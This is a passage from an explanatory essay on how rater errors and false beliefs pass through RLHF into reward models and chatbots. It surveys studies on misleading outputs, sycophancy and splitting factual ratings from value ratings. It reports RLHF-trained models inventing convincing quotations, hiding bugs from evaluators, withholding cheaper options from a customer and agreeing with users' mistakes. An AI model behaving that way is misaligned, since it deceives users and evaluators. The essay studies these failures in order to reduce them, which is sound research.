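Their theorem doesn't cover this case either. It says that a rater who sees the first $N$ steps of what follows will choose almost as if they had seen everything, because later rewards count for less. The error in the difference between two outcomes is at most

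$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r-\underline r$ is the range of possible rewards in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It limits the harm from stopping too early, but it assumes that the steps the rater sees are accurate.

Even a perfect simulator would leave some false beliefs in place if it showed only the result of the customer's own choice. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the \$950 one did, and the customer bought it. The outcome confirmed that the racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. To correct the belief that nothing cheaper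 was available, the simulator would also have had to show the options the customer didn't take. Liang and colleagues tested a version with full information, which also aligned satisfaction with utility. For medical advice, full information would require simulating what would have happened under the other treatment, which is harder to check than the outcome of the treatment the patient chose.

### Human errors before and after training

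An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), measured people's errors more directly by asking them to judge the correctness of a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs. The judges were 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

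The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had good reason to judge accurately. If they approved more wrong answers after training, the change must have come mainly from what they believed.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to roughly imitate how their evaluators checked code. The last two columns count only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

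| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers than the untrained model, which often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant evidence. The trained model's faulty programs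 were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard RLHF. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the original code that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage. The models' input was only a question, two answers and an argument, which isn't enough to determine which answer is correct, so the models could reward only how plausible the argument sounded.

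The model being trained didn't get much of the passage either. The code cut each one to 482 tokens, or word fragments, although the average passage had about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to check, Chandna and colleagues found that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun of the original setup, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. Because it couldn't learn which answers were correct, it could only increase its reward by making its answers more convincing.

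They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the failure to improve, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

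The original authors replied that they limited the information by design, because human judges also work with limited information. That is true of many raters, but the paper didn't mention the missing passages, and its own evaluators could read them. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let the reward model read the documents.

Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget to rerun only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model. They also accept that optimising for approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but that result no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can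 check the facts, would have had the same effect.

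## Audits: do reward models inherit raters' factual errors?

In Wen and colleagues' study, people approved many wrong answers even though they earned more for judging correctly. If a developer trained a reward model on approvals like these, the model could learn the raters' mistakes, and a chatbot trained on its scores could repeat them. There is good evidence that labels contain factual errors. Researchers know much less about whether reward models learn these errors, and very little about whether a chatbot then repeats a particular misconception.

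### Shared errors and scattered errors

Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one that is equally well written, and 70% of them share a misconception that makes the false one look right. If everyone chooses by what they believe, the false answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Under the logit rule, the fitted scores then favour it by

$$r_{\text{false}}-r_{\text{true}}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

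More labels only make this estimate more precise. Its standard error with $n$ labels is $1/\sqrt{n\times 0.7\times 0.3}$, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.3 with 100 labels and from 0.80 to 0.89 with 10,000.

Now suppose the raters share no misconception, but each independently makes a mistake 30% of the time. The true answer then leads by 0.85. If they made mistakes only 10% of the time, it would lead by 2.20. Independent errors shrink the true answer's lead, but they can't reverse it if they affect fewer than half of the labels.

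*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested the effect of scattered errors by simulating labels with error rates between 5% and 38%, with more mistakes on pairs of similar quality. Reward models got worse as the error rate rose, and standard Bradley-Terry models declined more than an alternative based on ordinary classification. The simulation didn't include errors shared by most raters.

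Pooling labels reduces scattered errors but amplifies shared ones. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), developers with several labels per pair normally take the majority vote. With five raters per pair, this cuts a scattered error rate of 30% to 16%. But if 70% of raters share a misconception, the false answer wins the majority vote on 84% of pairs, and its lead in log-odds nearly doubles to 1.64.

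These calculations assume that the reward model has no information about the question before training on the labels. But it usually starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. As a rough illustration, we can count that knowledge as 100 earlier labels on the same question, 90 of which favor the answer the text supports. The table shows which answer leads after the reward model also learns from new labels.

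| New labels | Text supports the true answer | Text supports the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, 70% wrong | True answer leads by 0.41 | False answer leads by 1.39 |
| 100 labels, 30% wrong | True answer leads by 1.39 | False answer leads by 0.41 |
| 10,000 labels, 70% wrong | False answer leads by 0.82 | False answer leads by 0.86 |
| 10,000 labels, 30% wrong | True answer leads by 0.86 | True answer leads by 0.82 |

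When labels are scarce, accurate knowledge from pretraining can cancel a misconception that most raters share, but a myth in the pretraining text can turn scattered rater errors into a preference for the false answer. With enough labels, the raters' choices determine which answer the reward model prefers. Most datasets probably contain only a handful of labels on any particular fact, so pretraining is likely to matter a lot. A real reward model also generalises from one subject to another. If raters usually favour true answers, it may learn to favour them even on a question that most raters would get wrong.

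### How often raters miss factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' fact-checking with their own. The crowdworkers looked for errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

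| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, even though those outputs contained the most. Complicated language did not reduce the number of errors they noticed.

The researchers designed the study and knew what they expected to find, so they aren't an independent panel of experts. Part of the gap may also come from using the most common of four crowdworker judgements for each output, since an error that only one person noticed would usually disappear. But this can't easily explain why crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive.

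Tone matters because it pushes raters in the same direction. If a confident tone persuades most raters that a false statement is true, their labels will share that error, even if none of them believed the statement before reading the answer.

Hosking and colleagues also asked separate groups of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors that other crowdworkers had spotted lowered it much less. Some raters may therefore notice an error and still favour the answer because it is better in other ways, so a label in favour of a false answer doesn't prove that the rater believed it.

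Planting errors in answers removes the need for experts to find them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write two long factual answers to each question and then inserted mistakes into one of them. Three non-expert annotators judged each pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time and otherwise picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time. If that rate were the same for every pair, a reward model trained on these choices would still favor the correct answer, by about 1.2 in log-odds, but less strongly than if the annotators had made fewer mistakes. However, the 77% average could include some pairs that most annotators got wrong, and on those the reward model would learn to prefer the answer with planted errors.

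Popular misconceptions are more likely to produce such pairs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, such as that bulls charge at capes because of their red colour and that all matrices are invertible. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for comment. Five crowdworkers, who weren't the misinformed users, compared an answer that supported the user with one that explained the mistake. The researchers told them not to look anything up. They usually favoured the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

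Sharma and colleagues had a language model write 4,096 deliberately deceptive arguments for each misconception, then used the one that a preference model (their term for a reward model) scored highest. The result shows that persuasive falsehoods can convince raters who can't check them, but not how often raters meet such falsehoods in ordinary work.

### Tests of reward models on factual questions

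The factuality test in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is widely used to measure whether reward models favour true answers. It has 475 questions, taken from what people have asked chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the accurate one highest, so guessing would give 25%.

To build the test, Malik and colleagues collected answers from various language models, telling some of them to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. They also checked some examples by hand.

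The top models listed in the paper scored between 67% and 87% on factuality. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average across the benchmark's six parts, scored 85%. Newer models may do better, but good reward models in 2025 still favoured an inaccurate answer in a substantial minority of cases, at least according to the two AI judges.

The benchmark results don't show where a reward model's mistakes came from. A reward model might fail because its raters were misinformed, because it hasn't learned the fact, or because the AI judges mislabeled the answers. If GPT-4o and Claude both labeled a popular myth as correct, a reward model that had learned the same myth from raters would be scored as correct too. Discarding the sets on which the judges disagreed removes many doubtful cases, but not the errors the judges share. To find inherited errors, researchers would have to check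 whether a reward model fails on the same facts that its raters got wrong, and the benchmark has no record of what raters believed.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which gives some clues about the causes. They used the Tulu set (270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o), the Skywork set (80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets), and both together. The table shows factuality scores for the best reward model from each.

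| Starting model | Tulu labels | Skywork labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Tulu 70B SFT | 79.6% | | 80.8% |
| Llama 70B Instruct | | | 81.3% |

With the same starting model, changing the labels made a difference of about 9 to 13 points, so labels affect how well a reward model recognises accurate answers. But GPT-4o wrote the Tulu labels and also helped decide which test answers were accurate, so part of Tulu's advantage could come from agreeing with GPT-4o's mistakes. The larger size of the Tulu set could also contribute. Neither set lets us trace a particular error to a particular misconception.

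Gaps in the models' factual knowledge may be another cause of errors. With either set of labels, the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Both sizes used the same labels, so label errors can't explain the difference. The larger models had probably either learned more facts or made better use of the labels.

Reward models can miss many factual errors even when their training labels are carefully checked. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained reward models to find incorrect sentences in answers to search-engine questions. Human annotators with access to web searches and reference works had checked the sentences. The main version of the model had an F1 score of only 0.34 for incorrect sentences. F1 combines the share of wrong sentences that a model finds with the share of the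 sentences it flags that are wrong. If those shares were equal, the model would miss about two thirds of the wrong sentences, and about two thirds of the sentences it flagged would be correct. The task was hard because most answers contained no errors, but a model with this score would make many factual mistakes even if its raters had made none.

Consistently wrong labels can also override what a reward model learned earlier. As a check, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on reversed Tulu labels. One of these scored 6% across the whole benchmark, far below chance, while one trained with the same settings on the original labels scored 60%. The first model scored so low because it had learned to identify good answers and mark them down. This result is weak evidence about a single misconception, though, because reversing every label teaches a simple general rule, whereas a misconception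 is an exception among thousands of labels that mostly favour the truth.

### Mistaken users and agreeable answers

Sharma and colleagues tested both people and the preference model used to train Claude 2 on their 266 misconceptions. The model scored the answer that supported the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", so the model may just have given higher scores to more detailed answers. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

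Crowdworkers also did worse on harder misconceptions, as we would expect if the preference model had inherited their errors. But Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The hardest ones were therefore those Claude 2 was least able to reject, and the preference model may have lacked the same knowledge. Some of them are also debatable, such as the claim that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic".

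Another of their tests suggests that the preference model contained relevant information that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. They started each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for an accurate assessment regardless of the user's own beliefs. The preference model then selected more truthful answers from among thousands generated by a deliberately sycophantic model. The added exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the preference model must have already contained some of the information needed to judge the answers.

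In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ran a similar test on public reward models. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. This could happen because the reward model favors agreement with the user, or because it fails to identify the right answer, in which case it might also score the mistake higher when the user expresses no opinion.

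Shapira and colleagues also worked out which rater labels produce this result. A reward model that can fit the labels exactly will score agreeing answers higher on average if the log odds of raters choosing them over correcting answers are positive on average. The shared misconception above, with its log odds of 0.85, is a simple case. It isn't always enough for a majority of raters to choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. The average is then $0.9\times 0.41-0.1\times 4.60=-0.09$, so the correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

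### Why raters might favour agreement

Raters could favour an answer that endorses a user's mistake because they like agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that such an answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. Raters may also share the user's misconception and so think the answer is correct. We can't tell from the labels alone which explanation applies, as with the two raters who compared rest with exercise.

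Most research has looked at whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, without asking what the raters themselves believed. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

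*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, found that raters' preference for agreeable answers was weak and depended on the dataset. The study used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers endorsed or challenged the user's claims. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

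| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for accuracy, because it is often strong when the user is right. In other cases the datasets show different preferences. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement. The datasets differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the different results.

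Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model could learn to favour agreement with users even if its training labels contain no mistakes. If most users in a dataset are right, good answers will usually agree with them, and the reward model may learn to use agreement as a general sign of quality. It would then reward answers that agree with a mistaken user, although no rater had done so.

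A bias towards style can have a similar effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that in its tests, reward models and AI judges chose answers with more formatting structure 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. Their choices also differed from people's in more than half of the cases involving vague or jargon-filled answers. The study links these biases to patterns in the training data. If false answers happen to be longer or better organised, a reward model with such a bias will favour them whatever its raters believed about the facts.

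### Whether trained models repeat the errors

A chatbot trained on a reward model that favours a false answer may not give that answer itself. Whether it does depends on how likely it was to give the answer before this training and how hard the training pushes towards high scores. We can put the lead of 0.85 into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

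| Chance of the false answer before training | After training, $\beta = 1$ | After training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 83% |

A chatbot that already gives the right answer is unlikely to pick up raters' errors if training is gentle, but aggressive training can turn a false answer it almost never gave into its usual one.

Experiments confirm that optimised outputs usually follow the reward model's preferences, though not always closely. Shapira and colleagues had a language model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, training on the reward model that scored 6% cut a language model's average on nine tests from 54.1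 to 38.0, but training on another that scored 22%, still below chance, left it almost unchanged at 54.2. They reported the best result from each training run, which may have hidden some of the damage.

Evidence from commercial chatbots is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, though some sycophancy was present before this stage. When they used the preference model from this training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

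More recent work shows that sycophancy remains common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time, on average, when the user simply stated it. But this is weak evidence about inherited beliefs, because a chatbot that had inherited a misconception would repeat it even if the user expressed no opinion, whereas a sycophantic one changes its answer to suit the user. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports such changes in models that rejected incorrect sums when asked about them neutrally but tended to accept them once the user did.

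Sycophancy may also have causes that don't involve raters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models change their answers to match sources in a conversation other than the user. When a user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often. This suggests that models give too much weight to whatever they have just read, and that agreement with users is one result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

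### An experiment that would isolate inherited beliefs

To find out whether reward models inherit false beliefs, researchers would have to vary what raters believe and keep everything else the same. They could begin with harmless, obscure facts that the starting language model doesn't know, along with some that it does. They would randomly assign some raters to read a short briefing with the true version of each fact, and the others to read one with a false version. Before labelling, every rater would state how likely they thought each version was, to check whether the briefing had worked. The researchers would correct the false briefings afterwards.

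All raters would then compare the same pairs of answers, matched in length and tone except for some pairs that deliberately varied the tone. The user in the conversation would sometimes state the true version, sometimes the false one, and sometimes no opinion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends similar controls for research on sycophancy, including questions with known answers and separate measures of agreement and correctness.

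Finally, the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels, using the same starting model and number of labels for each. They would test these reward models on new questions about the same facts, then use each one to train a chatbot and ask the chatbot the same questions. The results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
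|---|---|
| Inherited false belief | The false version scores higher after training on misinformed raters' labels than on informed raters' labels, even when the user states no opinion |
| Liking for agreement | Scores follow the user's stated opinion, whichever group supplied the labels |
| Liking for a confident style | The more confident answer scores higher in every group, whether or not it is true |
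| The reward model's own ignorance | Errors remain even after training on labels from informed raters |

More than one of these could be true, and the experiment would measure how much each contributes. Mixing labels from the two groups would also test the calculation about shared errors. If 70% of the labels came from misinformed raters who chose according to what they had read, the false version should score about 0.85 higher than the true one on facts the starting model didn't know, and the gap should be smaller on facts it did know.

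A limited search found no study that ran this experiment. Dandekar and colleagues' experiment with crash videos varied only beliefs about a car's abilities, and they didn't train a reward model on the labels. Shapira and colleagues come closest to the question, with a conjecture they haven't tested. They suggest that if shared misconceptions matter, reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote a question also labels the answers, because that person is sure to share the user's belief. This comparison wouldn't fully separate the two causes, since people may also enjoy agreement more when it is with themselves. Randomly assigning the briefings to raters who didn't write the questions would avoid that problem.

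A version without raters would cost less. Researchers could take an existing dataset and reverse 70% of the labels on a few chosen facts, leaving the other labels unchanged. This would show whether a reward model learns a specific falsehood when nearly all its other labels favour the truth, which Malik and colleagues' reversed labels couldn't show. It wouldn't show how often real raters share a misconception or base their choice on it.

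## Collecting and pooling judgements of fact and of value separately

A developer who suspects that raters' false beliefs influenced their labels has to decide whether to correct the labels. Doing so would be presumptuous if the raters were entitled to decide the matter, but not if they were only helping the developer find out a fact.

### What a label is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under "evidence", they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have a right to decide because they represent the public. The table shows what each role implies for a developer who thinks a label is wrong.

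| Role of the rater | Whom to ask | When the developer may overrule a label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Whenever the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | When better evidence points the other way |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | When better evidence shows that the community thinks otherwise |
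| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not merely because the designers disagree |

Companies have used more than one of these approaches. OpenAI used extension for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence.

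Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI asked raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could take this as a question about company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. This is plausible given the published instructions, but nobody has tested it by varying the role and measuring agreement.

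The rater who favours rest because they have the recovery rates backwards is a hard case if authority decides whose judgement counts. As a member of the public, this rater has a say in how much discomfort a recovery is worth, but no special standing on how often exercise works. Overruling the label would discard their values, while keeping it would act on a mistake they would want corrected. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. Raters could then judge how much discomfort a recovery is worth, while clinical trials supply the recovery rates.

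### Separate ratings for truth and usefulness

The simplest way to separate fact from value in a label is to ask a question about each. Some public datasets already do this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes UltraFeedback as having separate ratings for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, though GPT-4 supplied them all, not human annotators.

Ma and colleagues, whose reward models missed many incorrect sentences, used human annotators for the factual part. One annotator judged whether each sentence matched the supporting documents, and another then judged whether it was true. These judgements can differ. For example, if a document says that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, an answer saying Orwell wrote it that year may seem to match, but it is false because he wrote it in 1948.

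They then trained a chatbot on the sum of a correctness score and a weighted preference score, and compared this with training on either score alone. They tested it on 94 difficult questions from a search engine and 100 easier ones from a public dataset.

| Reward used in training | Fully correct, difficult questions | Preferred to the original model's answer | Fully correct, easier questions | Preferred to the original model's answer |
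|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48 of 94 | | 66 of 100 | |
| Preference only | 53 | 34 | 76 | 76 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 33 | 84 | 79 |
| Both | 59 | 43 | 86 | 85 |

Using both scores gave the best results on every measure in the table. On the difficult questions, training on preference alone lowered the average share of correct sentences from 88.8% to 86.7%, while using both raised it to 91.6%. But the tests were small, and GPT-4.1 judged both correctness and usefulness. A language model also supplied the preference scores, so the study separated facts from an AI's idea of usefulness. The study did not include a reward model trained on a single overall label from the same annotators, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to split the question.

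Adding the scores also requires a weight, which determines how much usefulness can make up for an error. Coyne acknowledges that splitting the judgements does not settle what the weight should be, but points out that a single overall label also contains a weight, which nobody has stated.

Other projects put the factual question first. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see reference notes and score each answer for factual grounding and safety before comparing answers side by side. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its comparisons from separate AI ratings of qualities such as faithfulness to sources, correctness and completeness, taken in a fixed order. When three other AI models rated the same 2,400 answers, 91.7% of the comparisons kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. This suggests the labels don't depend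 much on which model does the rating, though all four models could make the same mistake.

### Experts, fact-checkers and informed raters

Raters can't supply facts they don't know, however well a developer words the question. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, hired specialists in mathematics and 30 academic subjects at \$250 an hour. For general questions, annotators first marked each answer correct or incorrect, then gave their preference separately. The project used these judgements to build the test, not to train a chatbot. None of the systems described here has specialists decide questions of fact and a cross-section of the public decide questions of value.

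An AI fact-checker costs less than a specialist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google DeepMind and tested on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. It judged 87.7% correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to raters and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

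Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of informing the raters who judged the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations helped most. With these, individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and was about the same as without help when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They followed the verdict even though they had been warned that it could be mistaken.

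When raters saw evidence but no verdicts, the combined accuracy of raters and AI reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the raters with evidence worked later than the unaided raters in the comparison and many could have done the task before. In a later round, individual raters scored 82.7% unaided on the full set, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

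These results concern judgements of fact, and Jain and colleagues didn't ask which answers the better-informed raters preferred. Dandekar and colleagues showed that a video about a car's driving can change which clips people choose, but they didn't show that the new choices were closer to what fully informed people would want.

### Asking raters to suppose the facts

Another approach is to put the facts into the question. A developer could ask, "Suppose rest helps 40 patients in 100 and exercise helps 70. Which would you want?" Raters who accept the supposition no longer rely on their own estimates of the recovery rates, so their answers depend on how much they dislike exercise. Comparing stories with the same ending, as described earlier, is a special case in which the outcome is certain.

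The closest example of this wording is in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which gave language models two descriptions of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" For human labels, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues that many comparisons have no definite answer until someone specifies the context. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. The paper therefore proposes fixing the context first, then asking for a preference within it. But it is easier for people to suppose that a user is a doctor than to suppose that a treatment works when they are convinced it doesn't.

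The wording of a question can affect what an algorithm learns from the answers. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded their question about pairs of clips, algorithms trained on the answers learned near-optimal behaviour more often than those trained on answers to a neutral question.

A developer could check whether raters accept the supposition by asking again with the rates reversed. Under the logit rule, a rater who uses the stated figures should move towards rest by 0.6, because rest goes from 0.3 behind to 0.3 ahead. A rater whose answers hardly change is probably still relying on their own beliefs.

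### Correcting a label with a stated probability

Raters could instead choose as they do now and also state the probabilities they had in mind. Existing data rarely allow this kind of correction. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers, the label and often the time, but nothing about what the rater expected.

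An invented example shows how the correction would work. A user describes a headache, and a rater compares an answer that advises seeing a doctor today with one that advises waiting a week. Earlier comparisons have shown that the rater values avoiding the trouble of a visit at 1. Waiting costs nothing unless the cause is serious, in which case it costs $L$. If the rater thinks the chance of a serious cause is $q$, the advice to see a doctor leads by

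$$qL-1$$

The rater says $q$ is 20% and picks the doctor in 95% of comparisons like this one. Under the logit rule, a 95% choice rate means a lead of 3, so $0.2L-1=3$ and $L$ is 20. If the true chance is 2%, the corrected lead is $0.02\times 20-1=-0.6$. An informed rater with the same values would usually choose to wait, so the developer would replace the label "see a doctor" with a 35% chance of that label.

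The correction depends on how accurately raters report their beliefs, and the surveys of expectations showed that such reports are noisy. If the rater said 20% but acted on a belief of 5%, $L$ would really be 80. The corrected lead would then be 0.6, and the original label should stand.

Some recent projects record uncertainty about which label is right rather than about what will happen. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), 480 people looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. The study cites evidence that people are much more overconfident when they give numerical ranges than when they answer two-choice questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) asked annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and whether the prompt had a single correct response.

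*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to state probabilities and scores them with rules that reward honesty. One rule is based on the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability $p$ by $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Developers could use similar rules to pay human raters, but only for questions whose answers the developers will eventually learn.

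### When raters agree for opposite reasons

Separate records also matter when a developer combines the judgements of several raters. Suppose two raters compare an answer that recommends a bypass for a small town with one that recommends leaving the road alone. Rater 1 wants more visitors and thinks a bypass would probably bring them. Rater 2 wants fewer visitors and thinks a bypass would probably divert them from the town. Both raters give leaving the road alone a value of 0. All numbers in this example are invented.

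| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the bypass brings more visitors | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Value of more visitors | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Value of fewer visitors | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Expected value of the bypass | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Both raters favour the bypass by 0.4, so a reward model fitted to their labels will favour it too. But whichever of them is right about the traffic, one will gain 1 and the other will lose 2. The last figure in the table, −0.5, combines their average belief with their average values. It would be the same for any other belief, so if their values are on comparable scales, no belief about the traffic makes the bypass good for the two of them together.

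Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, so should the group. Mongin argues that unanimity matters only because of people's reasons, and here those reasons conflict. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment may all vote for a two-thirds rule because each side thinks more than two thirds of voters share its view.

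Mongin had already shown that the problem goes beyond odd cases. His theorem, from *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995), concerns a group whose members each satisfy Savage's axioms, so that each has definite probabilities and utilities. It asks for a group ranking that meets two conditions:

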